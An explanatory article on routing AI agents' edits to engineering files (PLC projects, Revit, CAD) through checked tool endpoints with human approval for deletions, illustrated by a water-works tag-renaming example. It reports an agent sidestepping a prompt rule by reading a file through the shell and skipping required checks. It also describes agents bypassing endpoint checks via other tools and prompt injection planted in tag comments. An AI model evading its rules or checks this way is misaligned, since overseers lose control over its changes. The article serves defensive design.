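# Checked tool endpoints for AI agents that edit engineering files, with human approval for deletions

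## Engineering files and the agents that edit them

A checked endpoint is a named operation, such as "rename this signal", that engineering software offers to an AI agent. The agent cannot write to the file directly. When it requests an operation, the software checks that the change is valid and that the agent has permission before changing anything, and it logs the outcome. Deletions also require a person's approval. The alternative is to let the agent run its own scripts on a copy of the file and have people review the result. The choice matters more for engineering files than for most others because their parts depend on one another.

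### Files whose parts depend on each other

An engineering file is a design or control artefact whose parts refer to each other. A CAD model describes the shape of a machine part or a whole machine. A building model holds walls, doors and pipes as objects with properties. A PLC project contains the program, signals and hardware settings of a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs a machine or plant.

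Deleting a wall from a building model usually removes its doors and windows too, because each of them stores its position relative to the wall. In a letter, by contrast, the other paragraphs stay the same when one is deleted.

Mechanical CAD has a similar but less visible problem. Many CAD programs store a part as a sequence of construction steps, such as drawing an outline, pulling it into a block, drilling a hole in one face and rounding off an edge. The program runs these steps in order to produce the shape on the screen. If someone changes an early step, the face that a later step needs may no longer exist, and the rebuild fails. Worse, the rebuild may succeed but put the hole in the wrong place. Assembly files can also break, because they typically hold references to part files rather than copies of them. If someone renames a part file in an ordinary file browser, the assembly may open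 with that part missing.

The basic unit of a PLC project is the tag, a named signal or variable such as the command that opens one valve. The program refers to each tag by name, and a table ties that name to a data type and often to a physical terminal on the controller. The engineering software compiles the program and table into code that the controller can run. An edit does not affect the machine until someone compiles the project and loads it, so a bad edit can go unnoticed until the next compile or, if it compiles cleanly, until a valve fails to open.

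PLC projects have become more text-like. Siemens sells TIA Portal, the engineering software for its own controllers, and Siemens' *TIA Portal V21 combines engineering efficiency with higher plant availability* presents a new export format that works with Git, the version control system most programmers use, "for the first time". The format covers several PLC languages as well as data blocks and data types. Version 21.1 extends these text sources to the hardware configuration, according to CAD NEWS's *Kontinuierlicher Zugriff auf neue Software*, which gives the end of November 2026 as the download date. The article adds that AI systems can process the text too. Text sources make a project much easier to read and compare, but they don't change how references are checked. A misspelt tag name in a source file still comes to light only when the engineering software tries to resolve it.

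### How firms control changes made by people

People also break distant parts of a design when they edit it, and engineering firms had safeguards against this long before language models. Many of these are in product data management (PDM) software, which stores design files centrally and tracks who may change them. An engineer checks out a file to edit it, which locks the file so that colleagues can read it but not overwrite it. Checking it back in stores a new version and releases the lock.

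Locking a single part often isn't enough. *Agentic PDM* (Shilovitsky, 2026) describes a product for SOLIDWORKS, a mechanical CAD program, that asks an engineer locking a part to choose between that part alone and the whole assembly tree around it. If an engineer edits a file without locking it, the product warns that the next synchronisation won't capture the changes. Shilovitsky is writing on the blog of OpenBOM, the vendor, so his praise for the product deserves some scepticism, but the problems he lists are common.

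The revision is the level above the single file. It is a state of the design that the firm has named and frozen so that purchasing and the factory floor mean the same thing by "Revision B". When a part changes, the subassembly that uses it may need a new revision, and then perhaps the top-level assembly. In Shilovitsky's demonstration with a nine-file carburettor, the user revises one part from A to B, the software also moves the part's parent subassembly to B, and most of the other files stay at A. He writes that engineers in many firms still have to remember these dependencies themselves.

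Release is the decision that a revision is fit for use, such as in manufacture. After release, nobody edits that revision, and further work goes into the next one. To move to the next revision, larger firms use a change order, which is a form with the reason for the change, a list of the affected items and the signatures of the people who agreed to it. Firms seldom erase a released item. They mark it obsolete, which keeps it out of new designs but preserves its record, because a machine sold eight years ago may still contain the part and somebody will eventually need a spare.

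Practice varies. A two-person workshop may do all of this with file names and memory, and TIA Portal had no export format made for Git until version 21. But in Shilovitsky's account of traditional PDM, the usual pattern is the controlled transaction, in which someone makes a change through the system, the system records it, and colleagues then build on the recorded state. A checked endpoint applies the same pattern when the user is a language model.

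### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026) describes how, in practice, the model proposes a list of steps, guessing at whatever it can't see, and the user carries them out one by one. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. The application shows the model a list of available tools, and the model answers with a tool call, which names one tool and gives the values to pass to it. The application has the call carried out and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next call. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An endpoint is the operation in the software that a tool call reaches.

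Many connections between agents and engineering software now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call tools offered by other software. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Internet für Architekten's *MCP*, an article on a German site for architects' offices, reports that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen the standard since late 2025. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026.

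MCP splits the work between a server and a host. The server provides the tools, and for engineering software it often runs on the engineer's workstation alongside the CAD or PLC program. The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policies, handles user consent and keeps the full conversation, while a server should receive only the context it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that a server asked to delete a tag usually receives the tag's name without the sentence in which the engineer explained what she wanted. The server can check whether the deletion is valid, but it is much harder for it to establish whether the engineer intended it.

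The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, gives each tool a name and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs, their types and which of them the caller must supply. A tool for renaming tags could have a schema with two text inputs, both compulsory. A call to it would look like this, leaving out the protocol's version number and similar bookkeeping:

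```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "rename_tag",
    "arguments": {
      "tag": "V101_OPN",
      "new_name": "A2_V101_OpenCmd"
    }
  }
}
```

The reply is either a result or an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again. A call without `new_name` fails schema validation immediately. The server has to look at the project to check whether the tag `V101_OPN` exists and whether another tag already has the new name, because the schema doesn't contain that information.

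Under the protocol, servers "must" validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, but there only "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, and hosts only "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A "should" leaves room for exceptions, so an engineering firm can't assume every host will ask. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement advises servers that need to connect calls to issue an identifier, which the model passes back. The protocol therefore treats four hundred renames as four hundred separate requests unless whoever builds the server provides a way to group them.

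MCP also does not require tools to be narrow. One of the specification's examples is `execute_sql`, which runs a database query supplied as free text. The protocol permits a tool that runs any script the agent writes, just as it permits `rename_tag`. One can therefore tell little from an MCP connection about how much an agent can do to a file, and has to look at the list of tools.

### What had opened to agents by late 2026

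Engineering software has only recently opened to agents, and much of this access is still labelled beta. On 15 April 2026, Autodesk's *Building for Agentic AI* (2026) announced its first public MCP servers, all of them previews. Agents could create and modify geometry in Fusion, its mechanical CAD program, but could only inspect models in Revit, its program for building models. By 1 November, when Internet für Architekten (2026) surveyed the field, agents could also edit Revit models through separately installed servers. Graphisoft had a server for Archicad in beta, Allplan had shipped one with its 2027 version on 28 October, and McNeel's server for Rhino could run scripts as well as single commands. Bentley was letting a limited group try a server for MicroStation. The survey found only unofficial community projects for Vectorworks, BricsCAD and Tekla Structures. For heavier industrial programs,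 Neural Concept's *MCP Bridge* (2026), launched on 19 October, connects agents to the CAD systems CATIA and NX and to meshing and simulation tools.

PLC engineering differs slightly in that the vendor supplies the agent itself. Siemens built its Eigen Engineering Agent to work inside TIA Portal, where it writes PLC code, configures devices, draws operator screens and checks its own output before presenting the work to an engineer for review. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) gives 20 April 2026 as the date of general availability. Siemens reports pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and workflows two to five times faster than manual ones. Siemens doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured the speed, so that figure is best read as advertising. The directory entry for *TiaCommander*, a third-party MCP server for TIA Portal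 in free beta, lists 16 tools with 166 actions in total, including hardware configuration and deployment.

### An example: 400 renames and 12 deletions

The following sections use one invented example. A water treatment works runs on a PLC project with 2,000 tags, of which 400 belong to its 100 valves. Each valve has four tags, for the open command, the close command and the two switches that detect when the valve is fully open or fully closed. Several contractors have worked on the plant and named tags differently, so the open command is `V101_OPN` on one valve and `VLV_207_Open` on another. The owner has now adopted a site standard under which every name gives the plant area, the valve and the signal, as in `A2_V101_OpenCmd`, so someone has to rename all 400 valve tags.

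Renaming a tag is a chore people would gladly hand to an agent. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes a similar task, fixing mismatched names between the electrical design and the automation code, as manual, slow and error-prone. Renaming is also riskier than it looks, because engineering software usually updates the name only within the same project. It can't update a control-room display or reporting database that another firm set up and that fetches the value over the network by its old name.

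The owner also wants to delete 12 tags that appear to be unused. The project's cross-reference list, which shows where the program reads or writes each tag, has no entries for them. But the list covers only the project, so a second controller or the same reporting database might still be reading one of them. An engineer can correct a wrong name once someone notices it, but restoring a deleted tag requires an older copy of the project or a record of the tag's data type, address and comment, which are deleted with it.

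One view is that the agent should change the project only through checked endpoints. The software tests and logs each of the 400 renames, whether they arrive one at a time or as a batch, and a person must approve the 12 deletions before they run. The other view is that the agent should get wide access to an isolated copy of the project, where it can write and run whatever scripts it finds useful. An engineer then reviews the result and merges it into the original, which stays unchanged until then.

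## The case for allowing changes only through checked endpoints

Most of the argument for checked endpoints comes from computer security, where researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for people and programs that shared a machine. The argument is more pressing for language models because nobody can guarantee that a model will follow an instruction.

### One checkpoint for every access

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. Some of them wrote their own programs, so a dishonest user could write one that attacked the system from inside. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, Anderson (1972) described a reference monitor, a component that stands between every program and all the data and lets an access through only if the permissions allow it. Anderson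 required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

These conditions are hard to meet for an engineering file. If the agent can also open the PLC project through a command line, the checks cover only the calls it sends to the server. The text sources in recent versions of TIA Portal make unchecked edits easier, because any program with write access to the folder can change them. The server also often runs on the same workstation as the agent's other tools, so the agent may be able to edit the server's settings and switch off the checks.

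The third condition favours small endpoints most clearly. `rename_tag` takes two pieces of text, so a team can list the ways a call might go wrong, such as a missing tag or a name that is already in use, and write a test for each. Nobody can write such a list for a tool that runs any script. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, implies that no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether running it would delete a tag. A good engineer can still read a forty-line script and see what it does, but she has to do that again for the next script.

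*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. An approval to delete an unused tag can become outdated in the same way. If an engineer approves the deletion in the morning and a colleague starts using the tag at noon, the approval should no longer count.

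Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when no one is malicious. In the water works example, the agent has to read tags, rename 400 of them and request 12 deletions. It doesn't need to change the hardware settings or load anything onto the controller. An agent with all 166 TiaCommander actions, which include deployment, would have far more power than the job requires.

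Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults says that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and staff may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. If the designer leaves an operation off a list of permitted ones, a user is refused and complains, whereas an operation missing from a list of forbidden ones succeeds and perhaps nobody notices. A filter that blocks scripts containing the word "delete" has the second problem, because a script can also remove a tag by replacing the whole tag table with a shorter one.

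Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for something like the approval step. Their glossary defines it as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

### Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions

Permissions alone don't stop someone who is allowed to edit a file from ruining it. Clark and Wilson (1987) took up this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, arguing that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records.

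Clark and Wilson modeled their scheme on bookkeeping. A clerk enters each amount in two accounts, so a one-sided change shows up when someone balances the books. In paper ledgers, clerks wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, much as engineering firms mark a part obsolete instead of erasing it. Clark and Wilson called a restricted change of this kind a well-formed transaction. In their scheme, users can change protected data only by running procedures that a responsible person has certified.

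Each part of the scheme has a counterpart in the PLC project:

| Clark and Wilson's element | What it means | Counterpart in the PLC project |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that the scheme protects | Tags, program blocks and hardware settings |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has checked yet | Every name and value in the agent's call |
| Transformation procedure | A certified procedure that turns one valid state into another | An endpoint such as `rename_tag` |
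| Integrity verification procedure | A test that the protected data is valid at a given moment | A full compile and reference check, plus a comparison with the wiring on site |
| Access relation | A list of who may run which procedure on which data | The agent may run `rename_tag` on the 400 valve tags only |
| Log | An append-only record with enough detail to reconstruct each operation | The change log |
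| Separation of duty | No single party can complete a sensitive operation alone | The agent requests a deletion and an engineer approves it |
| Certifier | The person who certifies a procedure, and who may not run it | The automation team, which maintains the endpoints |

Certifying a procedure means establishing that it leaves valid data valid. If the project starts in a valid state and every change goes through a certified procedure, then by induction the project is still valid after any number of changes, no matter who chose them or how good their reasons were. This is probably the strongest argument for checked endpoints, because it holds regardless of the quality of the model. But it requires a valid starting state. Several contractors have edited the water works project, and it may already contain broken references, so someone should run the full check before the agent begins.

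Clark and Wilson's rule for unchecked input also suits agents well. A procedure that accepts such input must, for any possible value, either make a valid change or make none. Everything a language model produces is unchecked input, even when it is well-formed JSON. The endpoint can reject an invalid change without working out whether the model misunderstood the engineer or followed a prompt injection, which is an instruction someone has hidden in text the model will read, such as the comment on a tag. A bad call may still be valid, and then only the permissions or an approval can stop it.

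Script access conflicts with the rule about certifiers, because the agent writes a new procedure and runs it before anyone has certified it. In Clark and Wilson's terms, an engineer who reviews an isolated copy checks the data after the script runs but does not certify the procedure. That can work, but the result is only as good as the review, and each new script needs its own review. A certified endpoint takes more work at the start. Clark and Wilson expected people to do the certifying, and somebody has to decide what "valid" means for a tag before writing code to test it.

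### Instructions in a prompt and rules in an endpoint

If the deletion endpoint requires approval from outside the model, a call without that approval deletes nothing. Adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent never to delete a tag without asking would take the owner of the water works less effort, but it wouldn't block an unapproved deletion. The model processes that line together with the task, the tool descriptions and any project content in its context, so its next call will usually follow the instruction but may not.

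An agent that usually asks before deleting is more likely to skip the question at least once when a job has many steps. Suppose the agent asks before 99 deletions out of 100, and that its lapses are independent of each other. The chance that it makes at least one of the 12 deletions without asking is then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Real lapses probably cluster, since an agent that has misread the instruction may skip the question all 12 times.

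*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant of the same name that Koushik Sen built at the University of California, Berkeley. Its prompt requires the agent to start each project task by reading a file called `SORCAR.md`, which holds the project's own instructions. An early version of the prompt merely mentioned this step in a section about something else, and the agent read the file first only 46% of the time.

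Sen then gave the rule its own section and worded it as a command. Compliance improved in integration tests, which are trial runs of the whole system, but got worse in real use, where the agent never read the file in 92% of 91 tasks. Sen noticed that the agent got around the rule by printing the file with a shell command instead of using the reading tool, or by bundling the read with other commands. He explicitly banned both and required the read to be the very first tool call. Compliance then reached 100% in integration tests, but the previous wording had also improved results in those tests, and Sen gives no figure for real tasks after this last change.

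The agent also failed to follow other rules in the same prompt. The prompt told it to run the required code checks before finishing, but it skipped them in 7 of 10 real tasks that modified code. Sen responded by naming the exact command and the file types that require it.

This is a developer's account of one system, and the numbers are small. The 92% may also overstate the problem, since an agent that printed the file through the shell had seen its contents, and it isn't clear how Sen counted those cases. Still, the results weigh against relying on prompts. Each rewording needed a new measurement, and a good test result didn't carry over to real work. A new model may require rewording and measuring the prompts again.

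KISS Sorcar also has rules that don't depend on the prompt. Before every step, the program compares the agent's spending and step count with fixed limits, and it raises an error when a task exceeds its budget. Because the program enforces these limits, nobody has to measure how often the model follows them. Sen could enforce the reading rule in a similar way, with a server that returns a state hash whenever the agent reads a file and rejects any edit that doesn't include the current hash.

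However, a rule written in code isn't necessarily strict. KISS Sorcar normally gives each task its own Git branch so that the user's files stay untouched. If the folder isn't in a Git repository, the program runs the task without that isolation. It therefore fails open, the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

In 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on what AI agents may do, called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

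### Revit's Read, Write and Experimental servers

Autodesk has applied part of this approach in Revit. Its public MCP server appeared in April 2026 with read-only tools, which Autodesk's Harlan Brumm called "safe for you to engage with your model without risking changes" (quoted in BIM Chapters, 2026). In a later post, *Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server*, Brumm (2026) explains that Autodesk chose this restriction because it wanted fast queries and accurate results before it allowed anything more.

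The server had seven tools at that point. An agent could find the running copies of Revit, search a model, fetch data about its elements, select elements, zoom to them, open a view and export views. The agent has to find the running copies first, because that tool returns the number that identifies which open model to use. "Read-only" means that the agent can't change the building model. It can still write files to the disk, because the export tool saves images, PDFs and spreadsheets to a path that the user can specify.

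Brumm also announced that tools for changing the model would come in a separate server, so that users could control what the AI may do. Autodesk has since released them. Internet für Architekten describes three variants with separate installers:

- Read searches the model and produces reports.
- Write makes controlled changes, such as swapping window types, duplicating a view or colouring rooms.
- Experimental adds functions for complex workflows that Autodesk is still trying out.

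An architect's office that only wants room lists can install only the Read variant. This applies least privilege at installation, and no prompt can make a search tool swap windows. The division is coarse, though, because the variant that lets the agent colour rooms also lets it change window types, unless the host lets the office switch off individual tools.

Accounts differ on when the write tools arrived. Internet für Architekten reports that they came with the Revit 2027.2 update on 29 September 2026. But BIM Pure's *Top 5 New Features in Revit 2027.1 and Revit 2027.2* (2026) had already described that update as released on 27 July, and Autodesk's announcement of 2027.2 doesn't mention a write server. An August article from Internet für Architekten still calls the public server read-only. Most likely, 2027.2 came out in July and the write servers followed between August and late September.

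Autodesk Assistant, the chat panel inside Revit, is a separate product with its own limits. It can edit parameters in bulk, according to Autodesk's help page *Revit Public MCP Server (Tech Preview)*. According to a comparison in AEC Magazine's *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, Revit 2027's native AI is blocked from changing geometry and from creating types and views.

The Assistant also keeps records. Escalante (2026) reports in *What's New in Revit 2027.1* that every MCP tool now logs its start time, completion status and errors in the Revit journal, and that the Undo menu marks changes made through these tools with an AI prefix. This helps users find out which tool failed. Clark and Wilson asked for a log detailed enough to reconstruct the operation. For a changed parameter, that would require at least the old and new values, which Escalante doesn't mention.

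None of this amounts to a reference monitor. Brumm encourages firms to run Autodesk's server alongside community-built ones, and Internet für Architekten describes a widely used community server whose `send_code_to_revit` tool runs C# code inside the open program. If an office installs both kinds of server, the agent can bypass Autodesk's restrictions, and Anderson's condition that every access pass through the checks no longer holds.

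The server also depends on the program underneath it. In November 2026, Autodesk's security advisory *ADSK-SA-2026-0023* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Revit 2027.2 and earlier. When imported, a maliciously crafted IFCZIP file (a compressed exchange format for building models) can place other files outside the intended folder, and Revit may later run them. Version 2027.3 fixes this. Careful tool design would not have helped, because the flaw was in Revit's own import function.

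Autodesk advises users to make a backup and to check the results of its AI tools before relying on them. Internet für Architekten goes further and recommends using Write and Experimental only on a copy of the building model, which a team should first detach from its shared central model. In practice, users of narrow tools therefore also depend on backups and copies, the main safeguard of the other view, at least while the servers remain previews.

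## How a checked write endpoint works, step by step

Renaming one valve tag in the water works project, from `V101_OPN` to `A2_V101_OpenCmd`, shows the order in which a checked endpoint runs its tests. The endpoint and its replies below are invented, but working software already uses most of the parts.

### How much one operation should do

The endpoint's developer must first decide what operation it performs, because that limits what the server can check. For example, after a correct rename, one tag has a new name, every place in the program that used the old name uses the new one, and nothing else has changed. The server can test all of this by comparing the project before and after the rename, without any information about equipment such as valves.

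A `write_file` endpoint would take a path and the complete new contents. The server could check whether the contents are readable and perhaps whether they compile, but it would have no separate record of the change the agent intended. If the new tag table has 1,988 tags instead of 2,000, the agent may have meant to delete 12 or may have lost them while copying. If the program uses the missing tags, the next compile fails; otherwise, the tags disappear without anyone having approved a deletion.

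Language models do make such copying errors. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent that a Brazilian software company built for its own programmers. When the team asked models to rewrite whole files, the result was often cut short or subtly different from what they wanted. CodeGen's edit tool therefore takes the old text and its replacement, and leaves the rest of the file alone. The team also observed that better tool descriptions, input schemas and error messages improved reliability more consistently than better prompts. These observations come from one company's work on ordinary program code, though PLC sources are now text as well.

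An operation can also be too small. If one endpoint changed the tag's name and another updated the references, the project would be broken between the two calls, and it would stay broken if the agent stopped there. A good size is the smallest change that leaves a valid project valid. Sometimes that is more than one rename. If two valve tags have each other's names, neither can take its correct name while the other still has it. The agent then needs a temporary name or an endpoint that swaps the two names.

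### Schema and permission checks

The agent starts by reading the tag. The server returns its data, along with an identifier for this particular read:

```json
{
  "tag": "V101_OPN",
  "data_type": "Bool",
  "address": "%Q4.0",
  "comment": "Open command, inlet valve",
  "used_in": 7,
  "read_id": "rd-58c1e0"
}
```

It then requests the rename and passes the identifier back:

```json
{
  "name": "rename_tag",
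  "arguments": {
    "tag": "V101_OPN",
    "new_name": "A2_V101_OpenCmd",
    "read_id": "rd-58c1e0"
  }
}
```

The schema check comes first because it takes little computation and doesn't touch the project. If the agent leaves out `new_name`, the endpoint returns "Input `new_name` is missing" and ends the request. The schema should also forbid unlisted inputs. Otherwise an agent could invent an input such as `"update_displays": true`, receive a success message and reasonably conclude that the control-room displays now use the new name.

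Next, the server establishes who is asking. It should take this from the login to the server and never from the arguments, because the model could write any role it likes into an argument. Permission depends on the role, the part of the plant and the release status of the revision. In the pseudocode below, each `refuse` ends the request and sends the quoted text to the agent:

```
user = account that logged in to the server
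tag  = project.find("V101_OPN")

if tag does not exist:             refuse "No tag has this name."
if user.role may not rename tags:  refuse "This role cannot rename tags."
if tag.area not in user.areas:     refuse "Area A2 is outside this task."
if tag.revision is released:       refuse "Released. An engineer must open a new revision."
```

Under least privilege, the agent's account for this job covers only the 400 valve tags, even if the engineer it works for is allowed to edit the whole plant.

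Many systems group such rights into levels. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, sorts programming agents into five permission tiers:

| Tier | Intended for | File access | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing | Read and search | No |
| `scribe` | Writing in a limited area, such as documentation | Read, and write within declared paths | No |
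| `operations` | Version control, builds and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Top-level coordination | Unrestricted | Yes |

The renaming agent would be a `scribe`, because every higher tier includes a shell, which would probably let the agent bypass the endpoint and reach the project. Even the `scribe` limits are too loose for a PLC project, because Madatha's software checks a file's path against a list of permitted paths, and one file may hold all 2,000 tags. An endpoint can check individual tags within the file.

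The two designs also check at different times. Madatha's software checks an agent's tier when someone installs the agent's definition, and it refuses to install a definition that declares tools outside that tier. After that, enforcement depends on the host. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the declared list, whereas Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce it. A server that checks every call itself applies the same rules whichever host the agent runs in.

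### Detecting stale edits

An hour may pass between the agent's read and its rename, and a colleague may edit the tag in the meantime. The server can detect this with a state hash. When the agent reads the tag, the server puts the tag's name, data type, address, comment and list of uses into a fixed order and runs the text through a hash function such as SHA-256. The function returns a short string, and in practice any change to the text gives a different string. The server stores the hash under the `read_id` and computes it again when the rename arrives:

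```
before = stored hash for "rd-58c1e0"
now    = hash of the tag as it stands in the project

if before is missing:  refuse "Read the tag before renaming it."
if before != now:      refuse "The tag has changed since you read it. Read it again."
```

*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a Python framework for agents with both of these checks in its file-editing tool. The tool refuses to edit a file that the agent hasn't read in the current conversation, and it compares hashes to check whether anyone has modified the file since. CodeGen has a similar read-before-edit rule, but only in its prompt, so it depends on the model's compliance, as Pinto and colleagues acknowledge. Given how often Sen's agent skipped its reading step, putting the rule in the tool looks much safer, although neither version can ensure that the model takes account of what it has read.

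The safety of a write also depends on whether the model or the server keeps track of the old state. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a stored file. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models, then replayed them in a PostgreSQL database while changing the data between the agent's read and its write. Each record had a version number that went up with every change. When the guard relied on the version number the model copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions still led to an unsafe write. When it relied on the number the software recorded at the read, no decisions led to an unsafe write.

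Most of the failures came from one model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version by chance, and the guard let the write through. The Qwen and Gemma models miscopied the number in at most 1.1% of their proposals. The risk would be smaller for the tag, because an agent is very unlikely to match a state hash by accident. Still, keeping the hash on the server takes almost no extra work. The agent passes back only the `read_id`, and a garbled one matches no stored read. The server needs some identifier of this kind anyway, because MCP requests no longer share a session.

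The hash also needs a suitable scope. If it covers the whole project, the server refuses the rename because a colleague has corrected a comment on some pump. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards in 1,600 scripted trials where the intervening change was harmless:

| Guard | What it compares | Harmless changes that block the action |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Whether anything at all has changed | 100% |
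| Version | Whether this record has changed | 80% |
| Predicate | Whether the conditions for the action still hold | 0% |

None of these guards let an unsafe write through under the conditions declared in advance. The version guard blocks every harmless change that touches the record and allows every other harmless change, so the 80% reflects the mix of changes in the test and isn't a forecast for other systems.

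The predicate guard can only test conditions that somebody thought of, which weakens its apparent lead over the other guards. When the researchers added five hazards outside the declared conditions, all five got past it. For a rename, the obvious conditions are that the tag still exists with the same type and address and that nobody else has taken the new name. Suppose a colleague then adds the comment "Do not rename, the reporting database reads this" to the tag. The conditions still hold, so the predicate guard allows the rename, but a hash of the tag would catch the change. A reasonable compromise is to hash the tag itself and test conditions on the rest of the project. If the hash raises a false alarm, the agent has to do one more read.

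The server also has to compare the hashes and write the change in one uninterrupted step. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. For a TIA Portal project, the server can request exclusive access before it compares the hashes and hold it until the change is complete. According to *TIA Portal Openness C#*, a community summary of Siemens' March 2026 manual, only one exclusive access can exist at a time, and the user sees a dialog while it lasts.

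### The trial transaction

Some faults show up only after a change is made, so the server first makes the change provisionally, inside a transaction, which is a group of edits that the software either keeps together or undoes together. *TIA Portal Openness* (2019), Siemens' manual for TIA Portal's programming interface, describes such a mechanism. TIA Portal keeps a program's edits only if the program explicitly requests it. Otherwise, for example if the program crashes halfway, TIA Portal undoes them all when the transaction ends.

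```
take exclusive access and compare the state hash
begin transaction
    rename V101_OPN to A2_V101_OpenCmd
    if the name breaks the site standard:     refuse "Name not permitted."
    if another tag has this name:             refuse "Name already in use."
    if any of the 7 uses has lost its tag:    refuse "Broken reference."
    if anything else in the project changed:  refuse "Unexpected side effect."
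roll back
```

The naming rule is a simple pattern, and the uniqueness test searches the tag table. The reference test checks that all seven places that used the tag still refer to it. The last test is possible only because the operation is narrow. A rename should never alter an address, so the server can refuse one that does without finding out why.

A compile would catch more, but Siemens doesn't allow compiling, saving the project or connecting to the controller inside a transaction. The server could instead save the project first, write a copy with the interface's archive function, make the change in the copy and compile it. This can take minutes for a large project, so it makes more sense to do it once per batch than once per rename. The server could also compile after changing the real project and reverse the change if there are errors, but the project would contain those errors until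 then. In either case, the server has to compare the result with a compile from before the change, since the rename may not have caused all the errors.

Other kinds of engineering files need different tests at this point. A server for mechanical CAD would rebuild the part and check for failed steps. A server for circuit boards would run a design-rule check, which tests things like the distance between conductors.

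Rollback may not undo every edit. EPLAN makes software for electrical design, and its *Transactions* gives an example of two renames that take effect together or not at all. But some EPLAN functions open an internal transaction, and if that happens during the server's trial, EPLAN commits the trial's edits up to that point. The software sets a property that shows afterwards that this has happened.

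TIA Portal's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if an error occurs after a program has asked to keep its edits. According to the 2019 manual, the software still undoes the edits, but *TIA Portal Openness C#* states that it keeps them. The request should therefore be the last line before the transaction ends. Endpoint developers should also test, for each operation, that a rollback restores the project.

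A rollback also cannot recall anything that has already left the software. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for agent transactions, therefore holds back external effects until the commit. If the endpoint also emails the new tag name to the firm that maintains the control-room display, it should send the email only once the rename is final. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent's whole task. The task commits only if it meets its conditions and leaves the data valid. Otherwise, the system undoes the steps or compensates for them, for example by sending a second email to correct the first.

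### A refusal the agent can correct

Suppose the agent had proposed the name `A2_V101_Open`. The trial fails on the naming rule, the server rolls back and the agent gets this reply:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "check": "naming_rule",
  "message": "'Open' is not a permitted signal name.",
  "permitted": ["OpenCmd", "CloseCmd", "IsOpen", "IsClosed"],
  "project_changed": false,
  "next_step": "Call rename_tag again with the signal name that matches this tag."
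}
```

The tag's comment is "Open command", so the agent can work out that it needs `OpenCmd` and try again without help. The `project_changed` line matters because without it the agent might try to undo a rename that never happened. Roman and Roman's error messages are similar. When an agent tries to edit a file that someone has modified, the message gives the times of the last read and the modification, and the name of the tool to call next.

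Such help can lead an agent that sees four permitted names to pick a valid but wrong one, such as `CloseCmd`, simply because it passes, and the checks so far would accept it. When the endpoint refuses a write for lack of permission, the reply should send the agent to a person and not suggest another route. It also makes sense to limit the number of attempts. Madatha stops automatic repair after three tries and then involves a human, but presents three as a default without claiming it is the best number.

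### Previews and tokens

If the trial succeeds, the server has made the change once, found nothing wrong and rolled it back. It can now report exactly what the change would do:

```json
{
  "status": "preview",
  "change": "V101_OPN -> A2_V101_OpenCmd",
  "uses_updated": 7,
  "other_changes": 0,
  "not_checked": "Displays and databases outside this project",
  "token": "pv-c94d17",
  "expires": "10:51:00"
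}
```

To go ahead, the agent repeats its request with the token added. The server then checks that the request still matches the preview, and makes the change for good:

```
take exclusive access
if the token is unknown, used or expired:      refuse "Request a new preview."
if the tag or new name differs from preview:   refuse "Not the previewed change."
if the state hash differs from preview:        refuse "Project changed. Preview again."
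mark the token as used
log the attempt
begin transaction, rename, repeat the quick checks, commit
log the outcome
```

The server replies with `{"status": "committed", "tag": "A2_V101_OpenCmd", "log_entry": 1047}`. If one of the repeated checks fails, the server rolls back, and the agent has to start again from a new preview.

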